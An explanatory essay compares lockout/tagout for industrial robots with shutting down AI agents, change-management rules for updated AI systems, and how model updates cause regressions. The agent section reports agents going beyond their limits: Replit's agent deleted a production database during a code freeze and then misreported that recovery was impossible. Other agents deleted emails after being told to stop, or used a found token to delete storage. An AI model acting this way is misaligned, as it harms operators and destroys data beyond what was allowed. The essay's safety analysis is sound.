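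The maintenance share is also a minimum, because a clerk may have left the detail out. It rose from 42% of cases in 1992–2004 to 73% in 2005–2017, but the space for descriptions grew considerably in 2011, so better records could explain much of the rise. As with the chemical plants, calculating the relative danger would also require exposure times, here the time workers spend within a robot's reach, which the census does not record. A fence keeps nearly everyone away during production, so one would expect most deaths to occur when people go inside.

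A larger study of all kinds of machinery gives a better idea of what goes wrong. Bulzacchelli, Vernick and colleagues (2008), in *Circumstances of Fatal Lockout/Tagout-Related Injuries in Manufacturing*, read OSHA's summaries of 592 incidents from 1984 to 1997, in which 624 people died. Nobody had attempted lockout in 348 incidents (58.8%), and probably nobody had in another 55. In 31 incidents, workers attempted lockout but failed through human error. In seven, a mechanical failure released energy even though workers had followed a procedure. The remaining 151 summaries were too vague to classify. Among the incidents that could be classified, 91% clearly or probably involved no attempt at lockout.

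Bulzacchelli and colleagues infer that lockout works when people use it properly. This is very likely true, but the figures alone cannot establish it, because nobody knows how often workers locked out and finished the job safely. If workers attempted lockout in half of all jobs, the classified incidents would imply that a job without it was about 11 times as dangerous. If they attempted it in only a tenth of jobs, the ratio would fall to about 1.2. The physical argument for lockout is stronger than the statistical one, since a motor with no electricity cannot turn.

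The study also shows that production workers need the training. They accounted for almost as many of the deaths as maintenance workers (16.7% against 17.2%), although the federal rule requires many of them to learn only the purpose and use of lockout. The rule seems to have barely changed the share of incidents in which nobody had attempted lockout, which was 59.6% before it took effect in 1990 and 57.2% afterwards. The total number of deaths may still have fallen, but the study could not measure that.

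### A death in Nebraska, step by step

The Nebraska Department of Labor's *Machine Operator Crushed by Robotic Platform* (1999) describes how a partial shutdown led to the death of a 23-year-old man at a meat packing plant. Conveyors brought boxes to a computer-controlled storage carousel, and a robotic platform weighing about 300 pounds moved up and down to transfer them.

At about 2:30 a.m. on 8 June 1999, a technician was repairing an outbound conveyor on the upper level. The technician had switched off the conveyor at a control beside it. Instructions posted on the conveyor also called for locking out the carousel, which would have cut power to the platform. Nobody had used the carousel's lockout switch, which was on the lower level.

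The young man, who operated the carousel, came up to watch. Apparently to get a better view, he stepped onto the inbound conveyor, just below the one under repair. His foot broke the beam of a light sensor. A broken beam was the computer's signal that a box was ready for collection, so it sent the platform, which dropped 10 to 15 feet and struck him on the head. His colleagues could not lift it off by hand. When someone cycled the main controls, the platform moved away and he fell another 15 feet to the floor. The coroner thought he had most likely died before he fell.

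The company had a written lockout procedure, and the man had received hands-on training in it. The company also had a policy of dismissing anyone who broke the procedure, which it had enforced. The technician had isolated the machine under repair but left the one next to it running. An inventory of energy sources therefore has to cover everything that can move into the place where people will stand, including people with no reason to be there. The company later put a protective grate around the platform.

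Ajin USA, a car parts maker in Alabama, had a lockout procedure but did not enforce it. In June 2016, a robotic arm there struck 20-year-old Regina Elsea while she was troubleshooting a sensor fault inside a cell, and she died of her injuries. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Auto-Parts Manufacturing Company Sentenced in Worker Death Case*, workers had entered cells without lockout at least five times in the 15 minutes before the accident, in front of supervisors who did nothing. The supervisors had themselves entered without lockout twice. Ajin pleaded guilty to a wilful violation and had to pay a $500,000 fine, the legal maximum, and $1 million to Elsea's estate.

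These cases bear on a dispute over the American rule. OSHA (2019) asked for evidence on when control-circuit devices could safely replace physical isolation. As of July 2026, the agency planned to publish a proposal by November, according to Safety+Health's *Trump administration issues latest regulatory agenda* (2026). In the agenda entry, reproduced in SAFTENG's *OSHA Plans to submit another NPRM for LOTO in November*, OSHA labels the change deregulatory and argues that technical advances may have made such devices safer. The change has a reasonable safety case. If most victims never attempted lockout, a slightly less reliable switch at the gate might save more lives than a perfect one downstairs. But that depends on the new switch being used by people who would otherwise use nothing, and some who would have used a lock would use the switch instead. The entry lists the risks as still "under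 development".

### An instruction to an agent is a tag

Software agents have no equally established procedure, and many operators rely on telling the agent to stop. This is like tagging a machine without locking out its power. The agent may well stop, but it keeps its access to other systems.

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with Replit's coding agent, which writes programs from users' descriptions. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody should change the software, and had told the agent to change nothing without permission. The agent still ran a command that deleted the production database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. It then wrongly reported that a rollback could not restore the data.

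Most of the details come from Lemkin's posts, including the agent's explanation of why it acted. That explanation is weak evidence, because a model can produce a plausible account of its behaviour even when the account is wrong. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable. He announced two measures that, unlike the freeze, restrict access: an automatic separation between development and production databases, and a mode in which the agent can plan and chat without changing anything.

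A stop message can also fail to stop an agent. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, described connecting the agent OpenClaw to an email inbox with an instruction to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages and continued after Yue told it to stop from a phone, so Yue had to run to the computer to end the program. According to Yue, the conversation had grown too long, and the instruction to confirm was lost when the software condensed the conversation.

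### Isolating a software agent

The steps for a robot cell carry over if the operator treats every route by which the agent can act as an energy source.

| Step for a robot | Equivalent for an agent | Common gap |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Identify energy sources | List its credentials, tools, queues, schedules and any other agents it can start | A key borrowed from an employee |
| Shut down | Stop new work and record where each unfinished task stands | A payment stopped halfway |
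| Isolate | Revoke credentials at the services that accept them | Access tokens that remain valid until they expire |
| Lock and tag | Block automatic restarts and record who may lift the block | A program that restarts anything that stops |
| Release stored energy | Hold, finish or cancel queued jobs | Jobs that another program carries out |
| Verify | Attempt a harmless action by every route | A test that fails for an unrelated reason |
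| Clear and restore | Remove temporary access, then reconnect safeguards before credentials | A debugging key that someone leaves active |

When the dealer wants to repair the refund tool, closing the assistant's window or ending its process often won't keep the assistant off, because many hosting systems run a supervisor program that restarts stopped processes. The dealer has to disable the supervisor's restart rule, along with the scheduled tasks and email triggers that start the assistant.

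The dealer should revoke the refund key at the payment company, because any copy still works if the key is only deleted from the assistant's settings. Many services also exchange a long-lived key for short-lived access tokens and do not check the key again until the token expires. With one-hour tokens, an assistant whose key is revoked at 14:00 may still be able to pay refunds until almost 15:00, unless the payment company can also cancel tokens.

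Queued jobs can still run after an agent is shut off, much as air left in a hose can still move a robot. A refund that the assistant approved at 13:55 may sit in a queue until a separate program pays it at 14:20 using its own key, so revoking only the assistant's key would not stop it. Jobs that depend on the revoked key will fail, but the queue may keep them and try again as soon as the dealer restores it. Somebody therefore has to go through the queue and decide which jobs to finish, cancel or hold. They also have to check whether each job has already run, since any restart can repeat actions.

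To verify that the assistant can no longer issue refunds, the dealer needs to send a refund request for a one-cent test order directly to the payment company, using the assistant's own credential, and confirm that the company rejects it. The dealer should not rely on the assistant's answers, because it can reply that it is offline for maintenance while its credential still works.

A rejection can also mislead, for example if the test order has the wrong number. Electricians guard against a broken voltage tester by trying it on a live circuit, then on the isolated one, then on the live one again. Similarly, the dealer can confirm that the one-cent refund succeeds before the isolation, then repeat it afterwards. Email, payments, the customer database and the robot arm each need a separate test, because the mailbox may still be accessible when the payment key is blocked.

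Some routes are open only at certain times. If L is the remaining life of the longest-lived token, r the longest interval between retries and s the longest interval between scheduled tasks, then watching the receiving services for activity gives reasonable assurance only after a time W of at least

W = max(L, r, s)

If the token expires after one hour, retries run every 15 minutes and the stock update runs nightly, W is 24 hours. The dealer can avoid the wait by triggering the stock update by hand and checking that it fails.

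Technicians sometimes need the agent running to find the fault, as they do with a robot. They can similarly restrict the agent while it runs by giving it a copy of the data and a test account, and limiting it to one action a minute. A permission that expires after five minutes unless the technician renews it would act somewhat like an enabling device, because access ends when the person stops paying attention. Five minutes is a long time for software, though, so the limits on what the agent can reach matter more than the timer.

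### Where the comparison with a robot fails

An agent's credentials can be harder to trace than a robot arm's power cables, because any number of copies can exist in settings, old logs, backups and other people's files. An agent that can read files may come across one. According to Jer Crane, founder of the rental-software company PocketOS, this happened in April 2026, when a coding agent from Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, hit a credential problem in a test environment. The agent found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider. The volume held the production database and its backups. Crane said the deletion took nine seconds. Railway later recovered the data.

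Somebody had created that token to manage web domains, but it also permitted deletion. An inventory of the keys the operator had given the agent would not have included it. The operator also has to search every place the agent can read for keys, or have the hosting provider refuse all deletions from that environment, whichever key is used.

In the PocketOS case, the agent was performing maintenance, not undergoing it. The same was true of an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS) in mid-December 2025. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make changes to a system, and that the agent had decided to delete and recreate the environment. A 13-hour interruption followed. Amazon blamed user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, rather than AI. It said the engineer had broader permissions than expected, and that any developer tool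 or manual action could have caused the same problem. It also said the interruption affected only a cost-tracking service in one region, and that it had since made peer review mandatory for production access.

The two accounts differ over blame, but both imply that the agent's access permitted the deletion. Amazon is right that a person with the same permissions could have done the same damage, but neither side published figures that could show whether an agent chooses deletion more often than an engineer would. A site that uses agents for repairs has to isolate equipment outside the job from the agent, much as the Nebraska technician needed to isolate the platform next to the conveyor.

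The dealer also cannot shut down remote services by opening switches on the premises. The hosting company runs the model, and the payment company processes the refunds. If the assistant has handed a task to another firm's agent, that agent has its own credentials and may keep working for hours. The dealer can ask the other firm to stop it, but cannot put a lock on that firm's system.

Finally, a padlock is visible to anyone who approaches the switch, and the person at risk of injury holds the key. A revoked credential looks the same as a forgotten one, so a colleague who sees an error may issue a new credential. The people a faulty agent can harm are often customers, who don't know that maintenance is under way. The nearest substitute for personal locks is a shared list of holds. Each person working on the agent adds a hold, and the system that issues credentials refuses all new requests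 until everyone has removed their own. An administrator can still override the list from anywhere, which is easier than cutting off a padlock.

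## Deciding whether a change needs a fresh safety assessment

Before a serviced or updated system returns to service, someone has to decide whether its last safety assessment still applies. Chemical plants have a formal procedure for this decision, and lawmakers have written tests for AI systems, medical devices and vehicle software. Most of these tests compare a product or model with an earlier version, so they cover changes to a harness inconsistently.

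### Management of change in process plants

In the spring of 1974, engineers at a chemical works in Flixborough, England, removed a cracked reactor from a line of six and bridged the gap with a temporary pipe. Nobody calculated the bending forces on the pipe, and the only drawing was a chalk sketch on the workshop floor. The pipe gave way about two months later, and the resulting explosion killed 28 people.

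*Management of change* is the procedure meant to stop such improvisation. In the United States, OSHA's 1992 rule on highly hazardous chemicals requires it for changes to chemicals, technology, equipment and procedures. Before the change, the employer must consider its technical basis, its effect on safety and health, any new operating instructions, how long it will last and who has to authorise it. The employer must also train affected workers before the restart. The rule lets the employer choose who approves the change, and many sites ask for approval from more senior staff when the hazard is greater.

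The rule exempts a "replacement in kind", meaning one that satisfies the design specification. Unlike a pump, a language model has no design specification that covers its behaviour. A new model version is therefore not a replacement in kind, even if it accepts the same requests, returns answers in the same format, and the provider keeps the old name.

Temporary changes need an end date. OSHA warns in its guidance to the rule that such changes have caused catastrophes and tend to become permanent if nobody monitors a time limit. If the parts dealer raises the assistant's refund limit from 50 to 200 euros for the Christmas rush, the record should name the day the limit goes back and the person who will check that it has. Having the payment company's system restore the old limit automatically would be safer still, because keeping the higher one would then take a new decision.

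### Substantial modification in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include systems for listed purposes, such as recruitment, and AI safety components in certain regulated products. A provider must put such a system through a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements, such as those on risk management, human oversight and accuracy. Article 43, reprinted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya in *Article 43 Conformity Assessment*, requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification".

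*Article 3*, the European Commission's official online copy of that part of the Act, defines when a change made after a system reaches the market or enters service is substantial. A change qualifies if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or modifies the intended purpose.

The European Commission's *Recital 128*, which is explanatory text, is worded more widely. It covers a change that "may affect" compliance and gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples. A provider often can't know whether a change does affect compliance without testing, so the narrower wording requires some assessment to find out whether an assessment is due. Under the wider wording, a plausible risk is enough to require one.

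The exception for planned changes also has two versions. Article 43 expressly exempts changes that the provider determined in advance, but only for systems that continue to learn in service. The definition excludes any change "foreseen or planned" in the initial assessment, which seems to let the provider of a frozen model plan its updates too. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Brussels think tank CERRE, points out that providers therefore have a strategic choice about how broad to make the first assessment.

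For most of the listed purposes, the provider carries out the assessment itself, without an outside body. This makes reassessment less burdensome than the term "conformity assessment" suggests. It also means the company that wants to release an update usually decides whether the update fits its own plan.

An update made under a plan declared in advance can still create hazards in other systems, as CERRE's example of a hospital shows. System A estimates each patient's surgical risk. System B uses the estimate to suggest anaesthetic doses, and System C uses it to set the alarm thresholds on the ward. The provider of A recalibrates it on newer patients under such a plan, and A becomes more accurate for the elderly. The update is probably not a substantial modification. But B and C now receive scores with a different distribution from the one their makers tested, so C may miss deteriorating patients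 even though C itself has not changed.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. One reason was the lack of technical standards. Only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems had appeared by October 2026, according to the updated version of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

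The amendment also creates an incentive to leave old systems unchanged. If a provider lawfully sells one unit before the deadline, it may go on selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. A provider could therefore lose this exemption by redesigning an old recruitment tool to reduce bias.

The amendment moves most AI duties for machines into the Machinery Regulation, which has its own definition of substantial modification. That definition covers unplanned physical or digital changes that create a hazard or increase a risk and require new protective measures. New software for the dealer's robot arm could meet it without any new hardware.

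The Act doesn't specify when an update stops being routine. The Commission must publish guidelines on substantial modification and listed them among its plans for 2026 in *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*. Its draft guidelines of May 2026 cover only which systems count as high-risk. CERRE suggests sorting changes by layer. It includes revised system prompts, new tools, reconfigured filters and altered human oversight among the changes that can affect a system's risks.

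### Medical devices and vehicles

American medical device law has the most developed system for approving changes in advance. The maker of an FDA-cleared device normally needs a new clearance for a change that "could significantly affect" safety or effectiveness, or for a major change in intended use. In 2022 Congress allowed makers to submit a *predetermined change control plan* with the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make the changes it describes without a new submission.

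The FDA's guidance for AI devices, which it finalised in December 2024, recommends three parts:

1. A description of the specific modifications the maker intends to make.
2. A protocol for each modification, covering the data, the retraining, the tests with their acceptance criteria, and the way the update will reach users.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks, including how the modifications may affect one another.

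Suppose a maker plans to use scans from new hospitals to retrain a program that detects lung nodules. The plan might require the program to find at least 92% of the nodules in a fixed test set, with no more false alarms than before. The plan would not authorize the maker to release a version that finds only 91%, or one that passes but also detects fractures. The main difference from the EU's exception is that a regulator reads the plan before anyone relies on it.

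Under UN Regulation 156, which covers vehicle software, an authority must certify a carmaker's process for managing updates before the carmaker may sell a model in countries that apply the rule. Each certificate lasts up to three years. For every update, the carmaker must assess and record whether it affects a system covered by the vehicle's type approval (the official certificate that a model meets the rules), whether it affects safe operation, and whether it adds or alters functions. If the update affects the type approval, the carmaker must go back to the authority.

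Unlike the AI Act's test for a substantial modification, Regulation 156 also covers the process of updating. A vehicle must have enough power to finish an over-the-air update. If the update fails, the vehicle must return to the previous version or enter a safe state. The manufacturer must also prevent the vehicle from being driven during an update that would make driving unsafe.

### General-purpose models and frontier developers

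A general-purpose model such as the one behind the dealer's assistant has no single intended purpose, so a change to it can't be compared with an assessed purpose. The AI Act instead puts duties on the model's provider. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains that a company modifying someone else's model becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the original training compute. Adding a prompt, tool or memory store involves no training, so it never meets that threshold, even if it greatly changes what the model can do.

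The EU's voluntary code of practice applies to the largest models, those with "systemic risk", and covers more changes to the harness, the software around the model. Developers who sign it agree to run a full risk assessment before release, and another when they have reasonable grounds to think that a change has materially undermined their case for calling the risk acceptable. The code's examples include further training, access to additional tools, more computation per answer and new ways of integrating the model into other systems. Developers who make such a change deliberately must finish the assessment before the change reaches the market.

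Between full assessments, the code calls for lighter evaluations at trigger points that the developer sets, based for example on time, training compute or user access. Developers also update their report on their most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as when a model hasn't changed. The code does not list a weakened filter as an example, but weakening a filter would undermine the developer's case if the case depends on it.

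The Commission's AI Office gained its powers to enforce the underlying duties for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and sent its first requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The code also requires developers to assign four responsibilities for systemic risk: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance (European Commission, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, 2026). These assignments partly serve the same purpose as the signatures in a plant's change record, but they cover the model as a whole rather than each change.

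Developers' frameworks first used numerical triggers for reassessment. In 2024 Anthropic required a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure that combines computing power with better training methods) or after six months of accumulated improvements from fine-tuning and similar techniques. Google DeepMind aimed to evaluate its models after every sixfold increase and every three months of fine-tuning progress. The time limits are useful because compute doesn't reflect improvements to the harness, the software around the model. In February 2026 Anthropic moved to publishing risk reports every three to six months.

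OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) relies more on judgement. It covers new frontier models that OpenAI plans to release and incremental updates with unexpectedly large gains in capability. It also covers a significant change in deployment conditions, such as a major new feature, if the existing report on capabilities or safeguards no longer reasonably applies. A change to the harness or a safeguard can meet that test, but OpenAI decides whether it does.

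It is harder to decide whether a model needs a fresh assessment when the developer uses it only internally. OpenAI's framework covers significant internal agents if they substantially advance the capability frontier. In September 2025, Google DeepMind extended its reviews to large internal deployments of models that could greatly accelerate AI research. CERRE explains that the AI Act generally exempts a company's own model if it is used only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. This limit matters because a developer may give an internal agent wider permissions than any customer would get.

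### The same weights with a new prompt, tool and memory

Suppose the dealer keeps the same weights but makes three changes to the assistant. A new system prompt tells it to settle complaints quickly, a new tool lets it offer customers payment by instalments, and its notes on each customer now last a year instead of one conversation. A medical device maker makes similar changes to a system that flags suspicious scans. The new prompt tells it to ignore very small nodules, the new tool reorders the radiologist's queue, and its memory now holds earlier scans. A carmaker also changes its voice assistant, giving it a friendlier tone, a tool that switches on lane keeping, and a memory of the driver's favourite routes.

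| Test | New system prompt | New tool | Longer memory |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Management of change, at the dealer | Review | Review | Review |
| EU high-risk rules, at the dealer | Outside | Inside, if the assistant judges who can repay | Inside, if the notes feed that judgement |
| EU compute threshold for modified models | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| EU code, for the model's developer | Only if the risk case is materially weaker | The same, with tools a named example | Only if the risk case is materially weaker |
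| FDA, for the scan reader | New submission likely, unless in the plan | New submission likely, unless in the plan | New submission likely, unless in the plan |
| UN Regulation 156, for the car | Record only | Back to the authority if it affects the type approval | Record only |

The instalment tool has the largest legal effect because the AI Act lists judging private individuals' creditworthiness as a high-risk purpose. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, a company that adapts an ordinary system for a high-risk purpose becomes its provider. From December 2027 the dealer could therefore have to carry out a conformity assessment, even though the feature took only an afternoon to connect. If a finance company made the credit decision and the assistant only passed on the application, the case for high-risk status would be much weaker.

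The new prompt has no legal effect at the dealer, yet it may be the more dangerous change. An assistant told to settle quickly may approve refunds it used to question, and with a year of notes to draw on, it may treat one generous exception as the rule. Testing the changes separately would miss this combined effect. Following the code wouldn't reveal it either, because the code binds the model's developer, who may never hear of the dealer's prompt. Only the dealer's own procedure, of those in the table, would require someone to check.

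### How sensitive the trigger should be

The case for reassessing a broad range of changes is that the size of a change is a poor guide to its effect. In the HDFS file system, adding one entry to a list caused an upgrade failure. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that made the model excessively agreeable, and a change to Claude Code's prompt made its coding worse. If engineers review only the changes that look important, they are relying on a first impression to judge that the rest are safe.

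CERRE argues that a very expansive definition of the changes that need a fresh assessment would discourage companies from improving their AI systems, because frequent updating is part of how they build and maintain them. Its paper had support or input from CERRE members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which would benefit from a narrow definition, although CERRE says they bear no responsibility for the content. The argument is still sound, because a reviewer who spends ten minutes on each of 50 changes a week loses more than a working day and is likely to start approving them unread.

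A rough calculation shows when an assessment should come before release. Let p be the chance that a change contains a serious fault, d the chance that the assessment finds it, and H the harm it would do. The assessment costs C and takes D days, and each day of waiting costs L. It is worth doing first if

p × d × H > C + D × L

Suppose the dealer puts H at 100,000 euros, d at one half and C at 2,000 euros. If the instalment tool has a 10% chance of a serious fault, the left side is 5,000 euros, and the assessment is worth doing if waiting costs little. If a reworded greeting has a 1% chance, the left side is 500 euros, which would justify a short automatic test at most.

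A security fix with a 5% chance gives 2,500 euros, which also exceeds the cost of the assessment. But if leaving the hole open costs 300 euros a day and the assessment takes five days, the right side rises to 3,500 euros, so the dealer should install the fix first and assess it afterwards. Urgency can also raise p, as when Microsoft's hurried leap-day repair caused a second outage. The formula's weakness is that nobody knows p before looking at the change, so every change still needs at least a brief look.

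Existing product rules partly answer the objection about security fixes. CERRE notes that the EU's general guide to product law treats software updates and repairs as maintenance if they don't affect compliance. It also says that aspects unaffected by a substantial modification don't need to be retested. This second rule is harder to apply to language models than to machines, because a new sentence in a system prompt becomes part of the input to every answer, while a new guard on a conveyor doesn't change the motor.

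Small changes can also add up. If a dealer accepts any update that raises the rate of wrong refunds by no more than 0.5 percentage points over the previous version, ten updates can raise it by five points without one failing the test. Comparing each version with the last one that had a full assessment limits the total increase to 0.5 points. CERRE proposes a periodic check under the AI Act on whether a series of minor updates has become a substantial modification. It concedes that this would add to the compliance burden, but one review of twenty accumulated changes should take far less work than twenty separate reassessments.

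A small operator can also use the predetermined plan. The dealer might decide in advance that staff may reword the returns policy if the assistant then handles a fixed set of old emails correctly, including several fraudulent claims it should refuse. Any change to the refund limit or to the assistant's tools or memory would fall outside the plan and need a second person's approval. An emergency change could go live with one person's approval and expire after three days unless somebody reviews it.

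## Testing an updated model against the one it replaces

The most direct way to assess a new model is to give it and the old model the same cases and compare the answers. Many operators compare only the average scores, which can rise even when the new model gets cases wrong that the old one got right. Such a case is called a *negative flip*.

### How a higher average hides new failures

Suppose the parts dealer tests an update on 1,000 old customer emails for which staff have agreed on the right response. The old model handles 800 of them correctly and the new model 820.

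| | New model right | New model wrong |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Old model right | 740 | 60 |
| Old model wrong | 80 | 120 |

Across 1,000 test cases, accuracy rises from 80% to 82% because the new model corrects 80 of the old model's errors but gets 60 cases wrong that the old model got right. These 60 negative flips are 6% of all cases, or 7.5% of the old model's 800 correct answers. Researchers call both figures the negative flip rate. Dividing the first by the old model's accuracy gives the second (6% ÷ 0.8 = 7.5%). The dealer can use the first to estimate how many customers will meet a new error, and the second to see what share of the old model's correct answers the update has lost.

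The two averages are compatible with anywhere from 0 to 180 negative flips, because the new model makes 180 errors and all of them could be on cases the old model got right. The averages also make the gain look more certain than it is. Only 140 cases changed, and if each had been equally likely to change in either direction, the difference between gains and losses would have a standard deviation of √140, or about 12. Chance alone would then produce a difference of 20 or more about one time in eleven.

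The correct answers lost in an update can be counted as a share of all answers or as a share of those the old model got right, and the two are easy to confuse. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) had models grade how well passages answer search queries, changing the model but keeping the prompt fixed. They report that GPT-5 Mini lost 28% of the correct judgements of its predecessor, GPT-4o Mini. But exact agreement with human graders fell from 56% to 36% on one collection and from 60% to 39% on another, so the newer model must have lost at least 35% of the formerly correct grades on each. The 28% is therefore possible only as a share of all grades, which means that GPT-5 Mini lost nearly half of the grades GPT-4o Mini had got right.

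The same change of model slightly raised agreement when a different prompt split the grading into a list of smaller questions. The dealer can't rely on someone else's test of the new model, because the dealer's own prompt may suit only the old one.

Losses can also concentrate in one subject. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, asked small models 2,000 exam questions ten times each. Llama 3.1 scored 1.6 points higher than Llama 3 overall but got worse on more physics questions than it improved on. Qwen 3 gained 2.8 points over Qwen 2.5 but got worse in law. For the Llama pair, comparing a single run of each model missed 42% of the questions on which performance had reliably changed, and a quarter of the changes it flagged were within random variation.

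### Predicting which answers will get worse

An operator who could predict which answers an update was likely to make worse could send those requests to a person or back to the old model. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for a signal that would predict this in six updates to openly available models, using two benchmarks each for multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming. They set aside the update from Llama 2 to Llama 3 as a special case because the new model was so much stronger.

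In the other five updates, the new model failed 25% to 29% of the questions the old one had answered correctly on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. The most extreme case was an update of Mistral that raised the score on a harder maths test by 1.8 points but failed 55% of the questions the old version had answered correctly.

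Sheng and Lu compared two types of signal. One type comes from a single model, such as its confidence (the probability it assigns to its own answer). The other measures how far the two versions disagree, for example by how much more likely the new model's answer is under the new model than under the old one. They first fitted a simple statistical predictor to the new model's confidence, then added one signal at a time and checked on held-out cases whether the prediction improved. They scored the predictor by the chance that it ranked a random negative flip as riskier than a random answer that stayed right, so guessing would score 0.5.

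Confidence alone scored between 0.82 and 0.85 on MMLU-Pro, and most other signals added little. On the harder maths test and on programming, comparisons between the versions helped most often, but not for every update. No signal was best in every case, and combining several rarely beat using the best one alone.

Even the good scores are less useful than they look, because they cover only cases that the old model got right, and an operator usually doesn't know which cases those are when a request arrives. On all MMLU-Pro cases, the score for confidence fell to between 0.59 and 0.63. Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests to the old model. Only one of the three examples they selected showed a clear gain, with about three more problems solved out of 164.

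All the models had nine billion parameters or fewer and dated from before May 2025, so larger recent ones may be more predictable and may regress less from one version to the next. When Yu and colleagues compared Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash with 3.8 Flash, both from 2026, only 2.3% of grades were negative flips with the simpler prompt. But many of the signals require access to a model's internal numbers, which the dealer, who rents the model, doesn't have. For now, a paired test on the dealer's own cases is a better guide than any of these signals.

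### Training a new model to keep old answers

Developers can also try to prevent flips during training. *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) describes an early method for language models, designed for companies that add a small trained component, called an adapter, to someone else's model. When Llama 2 replaced Llama 1 and the adapter was retrained in the usual way, accuracy on a sentence-completion test barely changed (72.7% to 72.9%), but 10.3% of all cases were negative flips.

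MUSCLE trains the new adapter further, teaching it to imitate the new model where it predicts the next piece of text correctly and the old model where it doesn't. In the Llama example, this cut negative flips by 40% and raised accuracy to 79.5%. The higher accuracy explains some of the drop in negative flips but not all of it, since total errors fell by only about a quarter.

*Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for image classifiers that have to learn new categories. The method makes training easier for the new categories, which forces the model to separate the old ones more clearly. This weakens the model on the new categories, so the method also trains it to imitate both the old model and a separately trained new one. *FlipGuard* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) covers preference training, which teaches a model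 to give answers that people like. FlipGuard pulls the model back towards its earlier version only on examples where training seems to have made it worse.

| Method and update | Negative flips, without and with the method | Accuracy or win rate, without and with the method |
| :- | :- | :- |
| MUSCLE, Llama 1 to 2, sentence completion | 10.3%, 6.1% | 72.9%, 79.5% |
| MUSCLE, Phi 1 to 1.5, school maths | 2.0%, 2.0% | 30.0%, 27.0% |
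| Ricci and colleagues, photographs, first variant | 9.2%, 6.1% | 67.1%, 67.2% |
| Ricci and colleagues, photographs, second variant | 9.2%, 6.0% | 67.1%, 65.9% |
| FlipGuard, one preference method on helpfulness and harmlessness data | 32.2%, 28.3% | 50.0%, 44.1% |

The FlipGuard row gives the share of answers that a judging model preferred. It is the least favourable of that method's results, and the win rate rose in most of the other tests. Still, the table shows that keeping old answers sometimes lowers accuracy. The loss was clearest for Phi 1, which had solved only 3.4% of the maths problems and so had few correct answers to preserve. Other methods need more computing power instead. An ensemble, which averages the answers of several models, reduces flips but has to run all of them for every request.

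### Safety losses that quality scores miss

A negative flip can also be a harmful request that the old model refused and the new one carries out. Ordinary quality tests contain few such requests, so they can miss the change.

Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples from a particular field, is a common cause of reduced safety in updated models. In *SafeTune*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small models on harmless material such as mathematics, code and legal texts, producing 16 new versions. Of these, 15 refused fewer harmful requests than the original models, on average across seven safety benchmarks. Fine-tuning on mathematics lowered the average refusal rate by at most 5.6 percentage points. Fine-tuning on code lowered it by 0.3 points in one model and 64.5 in another, so a developer can't predict the effect from the training material alone.

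The choice of test also matters. One medically trained version refused 80% of the harmful requests in one benchmark and 22% in another. In a second experiment, Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 1,035 loan decisions. Its general refusal rate fell by only four percentage points and its decisions improved, but the share of answers that used characteristics such as sex or religion to justify a decision rose from 67% to 96%. The original model refused only 8% of requests designed to elicit unfair lending, and the fine-tuned model refused none. A lender who tested only general refusals would have missed both problems.

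Fine-tuning can reduce or improve a model's safety. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) reports that one medical version of Llama 3.1 gave unsafe responses 59.6 points more often than the model it came from. Another medical version, whose training data included safety examples, gave them 35.8 points less often.

A second cause is quantization, a form of compression that operators often use to save memory by storing a model's weights with fewer digits. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested 51 combinations of model and number format. In nine of them, text quality stayed within two points of the original or improved, while refusals of harmful requests fell by at least ten points. In the worst case, a one-billion-parameter Llama model's score on a quality measure rose by 8.5 points while its refusals fell by 68. The largest models tested had about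 seven billion parameters, so these results may overstate the danger for large hosted models.

A hosting company can also compress the temporary memory a model uses while it reads and writes, without changing the weights. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) covers eleven models of up to 72 billion parameters. Safety behaviour broke down suddenly at six bits per number in some models and only at two in others, and a standard measure of how well a model predicts text did not reveal the problem. The dealer might see the same model name and notice only a slightly lower bill.

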